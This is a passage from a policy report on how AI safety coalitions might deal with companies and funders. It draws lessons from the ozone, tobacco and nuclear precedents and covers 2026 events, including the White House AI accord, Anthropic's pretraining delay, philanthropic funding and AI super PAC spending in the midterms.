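Poorer countries had a reasonable objection to joining, since industrialised countries consumed more than 80 per cent of CFCs. The London agreement therefore set up a fund to help them comply. Governments had pledged about $5.1 billion to it by 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. By June 2026 the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, including training for technicians and customs officers. The fund is not meant to subsidise multinationals. The *Decision XXXVII/6 Replenishment Task Force Report* (2026), from the treaty's technical panel, TEAP, deducts 15 per cent from its estimates for manufacturing to allow for foreign-owned firms that do not qualify. It estimates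 that the fund will need $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion for 2027 to 2029.

The 198 parties have together phased out 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. If they keep to the treaty, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over the Antarctic. Some of the replacements, called HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

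### Keeping the tobacco industry out

Cigarettes kill people who use them as the manufacturer intends. In the 1990s, lawsuits in the United States uncovered company documents proving that executives had known of the harm and denied it. When governments negotiated the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, they did not look for an industry ally like DuPont, which had supported limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Article 5.3 requires members to protect their health policies from the commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry.

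In November 2008 the members adopted guidelines on how to do this. The guidelines start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and those of public health, as quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. Officials at every level of government should deal with the industry only as far as strictly necessary to regulate it, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Brief Summary of WHO FCTC Articles and Key Provisions of their Guidelines* (2026). They should also hold any meetings in the open and refuse partnerships and non-binding agreements with tobacco companies. A company may still have to hand over data and answer a regulator's questions, but it has no part in writing the policy.

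*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the treaty reduced smoking, using national figures on cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015. The figures covered 71 countries, where over 95 per cent of the world's cigarettes are smoked. Nearly every country had joined the treaty, so the study could not compare members with non-members and instead estimated in two ways what would have happened without it. It looked for a break in the trend after 2003, and it predicted each country's later consumption from how consumption had moved with the economy, politics, the tobacco industry and human development before 2003.

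Consumption per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, and neither method found that it fell faster after 2003. In 2008 the average adult smoked about 150 more cigarettes than the model predicted, but this was within the model's 95 per cent range, which extended to 364 more. By 2013 adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies may have shifted their marketing to countries with weaker rules. However, only the predictive model found the high-income result. The analysis of trends found no significant change in high-income countries as a group, although it found a faster decline in Europe.

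The researchers acknowledge that ten years may have been too short to see the treaty's effects. In *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users* (2019), a reply on the BMJ's website, critics accepted the study's overall conclusions but thought it gave too little weight to the long-term value of treaties.

Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, found a more favourable result. They studied 170 countries, excluding China, over the ten years after each ratified the treaty. There were 24 million fewer smokers under 25 than earlier trends had implied, though the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.4 million to 47.6 million. The decline in young smokers was about twice as fast in countries that also raised tobacco taxes substantially. The improvement was largest in low-income countries, while rich ones saw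 a slowdown, roughly the reverse of the earlier pattern. Leaving out China does not explain the disagreement, because Hoffman and colleagues' global result was the same without it. The two teams measured different things, and a country can have fewer young smokers while its older smokers buy more cigarettes.

Both teams evaluated the treaty as a whole, so neither can say whether Article 5.3 improved policy. The case for keeping the industry out depends on the companies' record and incentives. Excluding the industry is also hard where the government owns it. In China, where state-owned companies sell most of the tobacco, the share of under-25s who smoke rose from 10.7 to 13.1 per cent in the decade after ratification.

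### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Later that year, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and circulate reports of failures.

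Joseph Rees (1994) studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the industry's position after the accident, when the future of the best-run company depended on the worst-run because the public would blame every operator for the next accident. Teams of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities spend a couple of weeks at a plant and then give its chief executive a confidential grade. The chief executives saw one another's grades at an annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant had to face the people whose businesses he was endangering.

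Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board blaming its management, and the company's top executives left. In Rees's account, the institute had real influence because it was backed by a regulator that could close a plant.

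INPO keeps its reports from the public, which encourages engineers to be frank but prevents outsiders from checking its findings. A group founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader sued for the copies the regulator held, and lost on appeal in 1992. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. Inspectors from both INPO and the regulator had missed it for years. American plants ran more reliably after 1979, but the regulator also tightened its rules in that period, so INPO's share of the improvement is unknown.

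### What separates the cases

A company makes a better partner if it can profit while removing the harm, if its product is harmless in ordinary use, and if an authority can punish it for breaking its commitments. The table compares the three industries with AI on these conditions.

| Condition | CFCs | Cigarettes | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can companies profit while removing the harm? | Yes, by selling dearer substitutes | Hardly, because they depend on people who keep smoking | Yes, because accidents and shutdowns cost them money | Partly: customers pay for reliable models, but a delay helps rivals |
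| Does ordinary use cause the harm? | Yes, but buyers only wanted something that cooled or sprayed | Yes | No, accidents do | Mostly no for today's models, disputed for superintelligence |
| Who can enforce a promise? | US regulators, then treaty members through trade bans | National governments, some much more strictly than others | A regulator that can close a plant | No federal authority in the United States with power to block a model |

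Today's AI models have most in common with nuclear power. The danger comes from misuse and accidents, and a disaster at one company would probably make the public angry at all of them. But the utilities that founded INPO mostly had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping a neighbour. Frontier companies compete for the same customers and researchers, so they have less reason to share what they know and more reason to look for weaknesses in a rival.

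Superintelligence is different because, for people who think nobody can yet build it safely, no version is acceptable, just as no cigarette is safe. A company that plans to build it cannot help much with a campaign to prohibit it. The company could sell narrower systems as a substitute, such as models designed only for biology or coding. But DuPont switched from CFCs because the substitutes promised higher profits, whereas investors currently value the leading AI companies for the prospect of much more general systems.

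### When the rule suits the company

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. Capture can also happen without anyone planning it, when regulators depend on companies for information or hope to work for them later. Bruce Yandle (1983) described alliances of "bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business.

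The ozone treaty was partly an alliance of this kind. Maxwell and Briscoe call its members "the green and the greedy" and count small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers. Yet the treaty also put the ozone layer on course to recover. A rule that profits a company therefore deserves a close reading, but it isn't necessarily bad. It is useful to compare the rule with a version that leaves out what the company asked for, which is how Congress ended up restricting HCFCs over DuPont's objections.

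AI companies differ in what they would gain from regulation. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks that the governor later vetoed. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic cautiously favoured it after amendments. A coalition can use such divisions, as environmentalists did with the chemical industry. Firms that already spend the most on testing will probably favour mandatory tests, while firms that let anyone download their models will probably fear such tests.

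### Partnerships and promises before 2026

Amazon, Facebook, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice with academics and civil society. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from it in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had not seen the partnership change the companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically, and that civil society's role was shrinking. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which companies that had sold the technology were unlikely to support.

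Companies can argue that a forum for finding common practice will always disappoint a member that wants a prohibition. The partnership did later publish guidance on synthetic media and on releasing powerful models. But Access Now had to consider how the other members benefited from its name, since a company can point to the human rights groups it sits with even if it has done nothing they asked.

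The Frontier Model Forum has no such problem, because it is openly an industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members fund safety research, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This sharing resembles INPO's reports of failures, but the founders did not create teams of inspectors to grade one another's laboratories.

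In July 2023 seven AI companies also made voluntary commitments on safety and security to the Biden White House, and others signed later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 of the signers on their public conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was just over half of the available points, but only 17 per cent on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some companies may have done the work without publishing it, particularly on security, where secrecy can be useful, but outsiders could not distinguish them from companies that had done nothing.

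In Europe, the law backs at least some of the promises. Most of the leading American developers signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, but Meta refused. Signing makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, though the act's duties apply to Meta too.

### The White House commitment

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, which seemed to open the way for an agreement between rivals. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one, formally named the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

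The accord did not slow anything down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised to adopt robust internal controls and have an independent external auditor assess those controls. Each company would also form a board committee to study the auditors' reports. The signers added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it.

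There is a fair case for signing. Audits can begin straight away, while a bill might take years, and because six companies signed together, none lost ground by going first. Legislators can also learn from a voluntary scheme which audits are worth requiring. Amodei told reporters that the risks were very real and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

Critics of self-policing make the stronger case about enforcement. The auditors report to the board of the company they audit, and no authority can punish a company that ignores them. The tobacco guidelines advise against non-binding agreements partly because a company can use one to argue that a law is unnecessary. Still, a promise can help campaigners later. In 1988, senators could hold DuPont to a pledge it had made in 1975, although by then the company also faced regulators and a treaty.

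### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and some state laws would have been overridden. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

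A company can reasonably argue for involving a court, because officials who can block a product on their own authority could use that power against a firm they dislike or to favour its rivals. Anthropic can also argue that passing a modest law will protect people better than proposing a strict one that fails. This is a serious argument, given that Congress had passed no safety standards for frontier models.

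The word "imminent" sets the standard of proof too high. A regulator usually wants to stop a model because tests cannot rule out a disaster, not because it can prove that one is about to happen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed Peach Bottom because its operators were asleep, without having to show that an accident was near. Anthropic's own proposal in June included a government power to block releases, which would have little practical use under this standard. The secrecy also did damage, because a draft that opponents and possible allies discover through a leak looks like an attempt at capture, even if it was well meant.

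### Six weeks without pretraining

In November, Anthropic decided on its own to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights against theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He considered six weeks very substantial in a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; it is half of a three-month lead.

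Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. A company would be unlikely to take these steps purely for show, since each one benefits its competitors.

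The critics' main complaint is that the training delay was too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction. But he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and its rivals continued all of their work. Lifland thinks that getting to very low risk would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause research now, partly to convince China that the United States is serious.

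Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits. He instead proposes legal principles, including risk assessments, outside evaluators with employee-level access, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The ozone case is a reason to discount a producer's opinion of what is feasible, since DuPont completely changed its own within three weeks. But DuPont had substitutes ready to develop, and Amodei has no equivalent. The delay is best read as evidence that one company will give up something for safety, but can achieve little by itself.

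### A coalition against a company

Twelve days before the essay appeared, a group of prominent critics had taken the opposite approach to companies. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which they signed, declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, using safety as a brand, weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), organisers pointed to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally.

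The Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, led the effort and published the statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that the statement had over 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The timing was part of the argument, because a listed company has shareholders who expect growth, and its managers may find the next delay harder to justify than the last.

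Anthropic's defenders can answer that if one company stops alone, less careful rivals take the lead, which is an argument for replacing a unilateral pledge with a common rule. They can also ask why the statement names only Anthropic when its competitors are in the same race. The signers reply that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and gains trust from doing so. That is a reasonable complaint about marketing, but it does not show that Anthropic is less safe than the others, and the signers do not claim that it is.

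The signers include both Nate Soares, who wants to halt the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. If agreement between unlikely allies carries weight, theirs should. However, they agree only in their judgement of one company, not on any rule that Congress could pass. Some signers also lead firms with a stake in the matter, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes openly available models, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs River AI. If a stake in the industry is a reason to doubt Anthropic's bill, it is also a reason to read these signatures with some care.

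### Which work companies should join

An operating partnership almost certainly has to include AI companies, because nobody can run incident reporting or test unreleased models without their cooperation. The nuclear example suggests adding inspectors from rival firms, a regulator that can read the inspectors' reports, and a public summary. The airlines' shared reporting of near misses also works alongside a regulator.

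An advocacy coalition has more choice. If it wants mandatory testing, it could welcome a company's public support for a published text, but keep companies out of its private drafting and off its board. For example, a company could endorse a text like the letter campaigners sent to Senate leaders in September, which asked for government standards in place of company ones. The coalition would also be wise to refuse companies' money, particularly from companies or executives who also fund election campaigns. If the coalition wants to prohibit superintelligence, the companies trying to build it belong outside, although their staff may be valuable witnesses.

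Companies that buy AI may be better coalition members than companies that sell it. Johnson Wax, which bought CFCs but did not make them, did more to influence DuPont in the 1970s than most politicians could. Banks, hospitals and insurers are in a similar position today. They lose money when a model fails or an attacker uses one against them, and they could refuse to buy from any developer that does not allow outside audits.

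## Who pays: philanthropy and election money

Coalitions that turn down money from AI companies still have to pay staff, and small donations rarely cover salaries in a technical field. Most groups working on advanced AI risk therefore depend on foundations and rich individuals. US tax law bars charities from supporting or opposing candidates, so donors who want to influence elections mostly use super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not donate to candidates. In 2026, AI companies, their executives and their investors supplied much of the super PAC money spent on AI-related campaigns.

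### What a foundation can do

Foundations can pay university researchers to study a danger years before any politician asks about it, because they have endowments and don't answer to voters or customers. A government department usually needs a legislature's approval to spend money on a new danger, and legislators seldom fund work on something that hasn't happened yet. A company can move faster, but few people will trust its studies of its own industry. Foundations can also keep funding researchers after the press loses interest, so when the next crisis comes, the experts are still in their jobs and already know one another.

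Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, call philanthropic money "risk capital". They wanted foundations to set up a provisional international body for AI without waiting for governments to negotiate one. Deb is a managing director at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, so he was partly arguing for a bigger role for his own profession. They estimate that private US foundations granted more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023. About a third of it went to governance and policy, or roughly $17 million a year for issues ranging from biased sentencing software to catastrophic risk.

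The independence has a cost, since nobody can vote out trustees who back a bad idea for ten years.

### Carnegie and the Nunn–Lugar programme

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation endowed by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, had already paid for research on arms control and for contacts between American and Soviet experts through its Avoiding Nuclear War programme (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2012). The Commonwealth Club, a public affairs forum in California, traces the plan for securing the weapons to a 1990–91 team of Harvard and Stanford scholars funded mainly by Carnegie. Ashton Carter of Harvard and William Perry of Stanford, who both later became secretaries of defense, led the thinking.

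Carter was the main author of a study of the Soviet arsenal. Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, arranged for him to meet two senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar, according to Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report*. The MacArthur Foundation paid for other meetings between the senators and experts. A broader aid plan of Nunn's had failed that autumn because it looked like foreign aid. The new bill used defence money to dismantle weapons that could reach the United States. The Senate passed it 86 to 8, and it became law on 12 December 1991.

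The law allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million in the first year. For 2013 the Obama administration was still requesting about $880 million for this kind of work in the former Soviet states, including $519.1 million for the Defense Department's programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. No foundation could have supplied such sums. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) reports that the programme had helped deactivate 7,616 warheads from a 1994 stock of about 13,300, destroy 926 of 1,473 intercontinental missiles and 33 of 48 missile submarines, and seal all 194 nuclear test tunnels and holes.

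The scorecard doesn't show how many of these weapons Russia would have scrapped anyway, given its arms control treaties and collapsing budget. It is also unclear how much credit Carnegie deserves, because Nunn was looking for a plan before he met Carter, and much of the story comes from Carnegie and the people it paid. Open Philanthropy, itself a large grant-maker, distinguishes the introduction to the senators from the earlier Carnegie and MacArthur grants, which had built up the field over more than a decade. It found that its sources covered the grants less well. The grants were probably also harder to replace, because many people in Washington could have arranged a meeting, but nobody could have trained a group of nuclear experts in the few weeks between the failed bill and the successful one.

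### The MacArthur Foundation's exit

In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would stop making nuclear grants, with the last ones due by 2023. In some years it had supplied close to half of all foundation money in the field. It had funded a time-limited effort to end the production of material for nuclear bombs, and an outside evaluation found that governments were not moving toward that goal. Leaving was reasonable by the foundation's own target, but experts needed mainly in a crisis will usually look like a poor investment between crises. Within a year of the announcement, Russia had invaded Ukraine and Russian leaders were making nuclear threats.

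Foundation giving for nuclear security fell from around $50 million a year to around $30 million, by rough estimates. Other donors have filled only part of the gap. In April 2025, a group led by Carnegie pledged $10.2 million to strengthen nuclear expertise, including on how nuclear weapons interact with AI (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). Even if the group spent it all in one year, it would cover only about half of that year's shortfall.

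The effect on policy is much harder to see. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor, but a few more grants would hardly have stopped the two governments from letting it lapse. A likelier loss is of future experts, because think tanks that lose a large donor tend to stop hiring junior staff first. That loss would become visible only years later, when a senator like Nunn needed the advice of an expert like Carter.

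Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps a copy of MacArthur's 2024 reflections on its nuclear grants, treats the foundation's exit from that field as a lesson for funders of AI safety. MacArthur did at least give its grantees about two years' notice. An AI coalition could ask every large donor to promise the same notice in writing.

### Who funds work on AI

MacArthur now helps lead one of the largest philanthropic programmes on AI. The table compares it with three other major funders, using the sums each has announced.

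| Funder | Where the money comes from | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna | More than $4 billion for all causes by late 2025; a single call that year offered $40 million for technical AI safety | Safety research and AI policy, alongside causes such as global health |
| Humanity AI | Ten foundations, led by MacArthur and Omidyar Network | $500 million over five years, announced in October 2025 | AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security |
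| OpenAI Foundation | A stake in OpenAI, about 26 per cent in October 2025 | $25 billion, with no fixed end date | Health research and protection against AI risks |
| Future of Life Institute | Mostly a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum | About $665 million when valued | Campaigns, policy work and research grants |

These figures are too different to add together. Coefficient Giving's total includes malaria nets as well as AI, the OpenAI Foundation's is a promise that also covers curing diseases, and Buterin's was a one-time gift. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about six times the annual rate Harris and Deb found for AI governance, but it covers five subjects, and only some of the grants will concern advanced AI risk.

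Some of the same funders also run coalitions. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Atlantic Council and AI Safety Asia. It coordinates members' work on policy, campaign messages, safer AI systems, markets and cooperation between middle powers. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also published the similarly named declaration, and Frank McCourt, a property billionaire who founded Project Liberty. Three of the five organisations on its steering committee (Omidyar Network, the Future of Life Institute and Project Liberty) have large sums of their own to spend, so a small member that disagrees with the committee may risk losing future funding.

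### Fortunes made in AI

Critics of AI safety groups often say that a few billionaires have bought the field. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding AI specialists in congressional offices through the Horizon Institute. Defenders answered that scientific societies have placed fellows in Congress for decades and that legislators need technical help. That is true, but a scientific society has thousands of members, whereas most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from one couple.

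The charge is more serious when the donor's wealth comes from AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The OpenAI Foundation is in the most awkward position because it owns 26 per cent of OpenAI. A $100 billion fall in the company's value would cost the foundation $26 billion, more than its entire commitment, so a law that slowed OpenAI down could shrink the budget for making AI safe. Much more money of this kind is coming. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the company's shares have traded publicly since November.

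Funders can reply that they have taken precautions. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit, so they no longer profit from it personally, although the money available for grants still rises and falls with the company. Funders can more convincingly point to what their grantees do. The Center for AI Safety organised the November statement against Anthropic after receiving several million dollars from Open Philanthropy. The donor's investment clearly did not keep that group silent, but this case doesn't show whether it influenced groups that decided to keep quiet.

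If every group refused money connected with AI, safety research would lose one of its largest supporters, at no loss to the companies. Other funding has its own limits, since a government can cut off a critic and members' fees would support a far smaller field.

Carnegie's role in 1991 suggests that it is more useful to ask whether a funder's income depends on the policy outcome than whether its fortune is clean. Andrew Carnegie's mills had made armour plate for warships, but by 1991 the foundation's income came from a broad portfolio and did not depend on whether arms control succeeded. The older foundations in Humanity AI are in a similar position, apart from the technology shares that nearly every endowment holds. A coalition that wants people to trust its position on binding rules would do well to pay its policy staff from foundations like these. Money from AI fortunes could fund technical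 research, where other scientists can check the results.

### Two networks of super PACs

The super PAC network Leading the Future began in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. According to Stan's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm with large AI investments, gave $25 million each, and the other main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that by April the network said it had raised more than $140 million.

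Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to oppose it. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which has given at least $20 million to a non-profit in the network on condition that none of it is spent on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Even so, a gift that pays for policy advertisements frees other donors' money for candidates. Amodei gave another $1 million of his own. Carson also co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the September letter to Senate leaders. A legislator who distrusts Anthropic could therefore doubt the letter, even though Anthropic did not write it.

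Both networks have one arm for each party. Leading the Future spends on Democrats through Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission. Public First uses Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. The arms' names don't mention AI, and often their advertisements don't either, as The Texas Tribune (2026) found in the Texas primaries. Voters may therefore not know that an advertisement is connected to AI.

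### What each tracker counts

Published totals for AI money in the midterms range from about $50 million to $250 million, mainly because they measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds up donations, including those to groups that hide their donors. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* uses official filings up to 11 November to count what each network spent on candidates. The researcher Molly White tracks a wider set of AI committees, and her *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) combines them with the much richer cryptocurrency industry. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) relies on a count by the news site Transformer.

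| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rogelberg | Over $50 million | Spending by AI super PACs up to late June: $22 million for lighter rules, nearly $28 million for stronger ones |
| Sledge | $50.7 million | The two networks' spending in primaries |
| PaidForPolitics | $62.8 million | The two networks' spending on candidates: $36.0 million by Leading the Future, $26.8 million by Public First |
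| Stan, from White's tracker | $79 million | All AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats |
| Campaign Legal Center | Over $180 million | Gifts by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups with hidden donors |
| White | $250 million | Crypto and AI spending together |

Gifts exceed spending partly because groups had not spent everything. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. PaidForPolitics also leaves out of its spending total $47.0 million that committees on that side passed to other political committees. Much of this was probably Leading the Future funding its own two arms, so counting both the transfers and the advertisements would count the same dollars twice.

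### The Bores primary

The networks fought hardest over a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act and wanted to pass AI rules in Congress too. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him and Public First spent $15.0 million for him, by PaidForPolitics' count. Rogelberg puts the support at $19 million, and City & State (2026), using Politico's tally, puts it at around $18 million. The higher figures include spending by other groups. City & State's figure includes a super PAC financed by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, and Tech Influence Watch's *Recent expenditures* lists purchases by Guardrails Alliance, a self-described group of workers and activists.

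Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, by 35 per cent to 39 with most votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Gothamist reports that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into a super PAC for Lasher, his former aide. The sums on each side were about equal when that money is included, though Bores's side had twice as much without it.

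The result was not a clear win for Leading the Future either. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them and promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. Lasher had been the favourite anyway, according to Rogelberg. Nobody knows how Bores would have done without either network, and the attacks may even have helped him by making him famous when he had been a little-known legislator.

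### November, and why a win rate shows little

The AI groups then largely avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone on competitive races in the general election. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending on a close race supported Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Graham, according to Stan, while White counts nearly $4.1 million of AI money.

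Public First did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost his seat. In Alabama it put $960,000 into the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, a Republican who lost in November. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

A super PAC can easily improve its success rate by backing favourites. One that backs 90 candidates who each have a 98 per cent chance of winning, and 10 in toss-up races, can expect about 93 winners even if its money has no effect. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that the AI networks imitated, claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

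Looking only at close races is of limited help. If money raised the chances of those 10 toss-up candidates from 50 to 55 per cent, the super PAC would gain half a seat on average, while luck typically shifts the result by about one and a half seats. A researcher would need about 400 toss-up races to tell an effect of that size from chance, and the races would have to be independent, which they aren't when the whole country swings one way.

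Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, credits the success of his own slate largely to a strong Democratic year in 2026, in which the party did more than four points better than public polls had suggested. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, and many would have lost without AI money. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but that claim has the same weakness as Fairshake's 92 per cent. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives some of the credit to anger over data centres, which neither network had paid to encourage. Losing records can also mislead because donors often spend most on candidates who are already in trouble.

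The money may have its main effect on what legislators do rather than on who wins elections. Adam Kovacevich, who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending is partly a signal to politicians that Leading the Future will attack them if they lead on AI regulation without the industry, or that Public First will defend them if they lead on it. A legislator who saw $8 million of advertisements against Bores might quietly decide not to sponsor a bill, and win rates would not reflect that decision. To test for this effect, someone would have to compare what legislators sponsored before and after the primary, especially those who expect a close race themselves.

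## What the public can contribute

Members of the public can put pressure on politicians through votes, protests and petitions. They can also judge how much risk is acceptable, ideally after hearing evidence and discussing it. Their consent gives a rule legitimacy, so that people follow it and later governments hesitate to repeal it. A campaign can supply pressure without supplying judgement or consent. For example, a protest by a million people may worry a president, but the protesters can't use it to decide how strict a safety test should be.

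### The Nuclear Freeze campaign

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told them that most Americans would support asking both countries to stop. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed that the two governments end the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she and another activist planned to win over peace groups first, then churches, unions and other large organisations, then the general public, and only then take the idea into elections.

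In November 1980, local volunteers in western Massachusetts put a nuclear weapons freeze on the ballot, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. It passed in 30 of the 33 communities that voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. The organisers wanted to keep the support of Reagan voters, so they turned down offers from East Coast peace groups to house the campaign and instead set up its headquarters in St Louis, Missouri.

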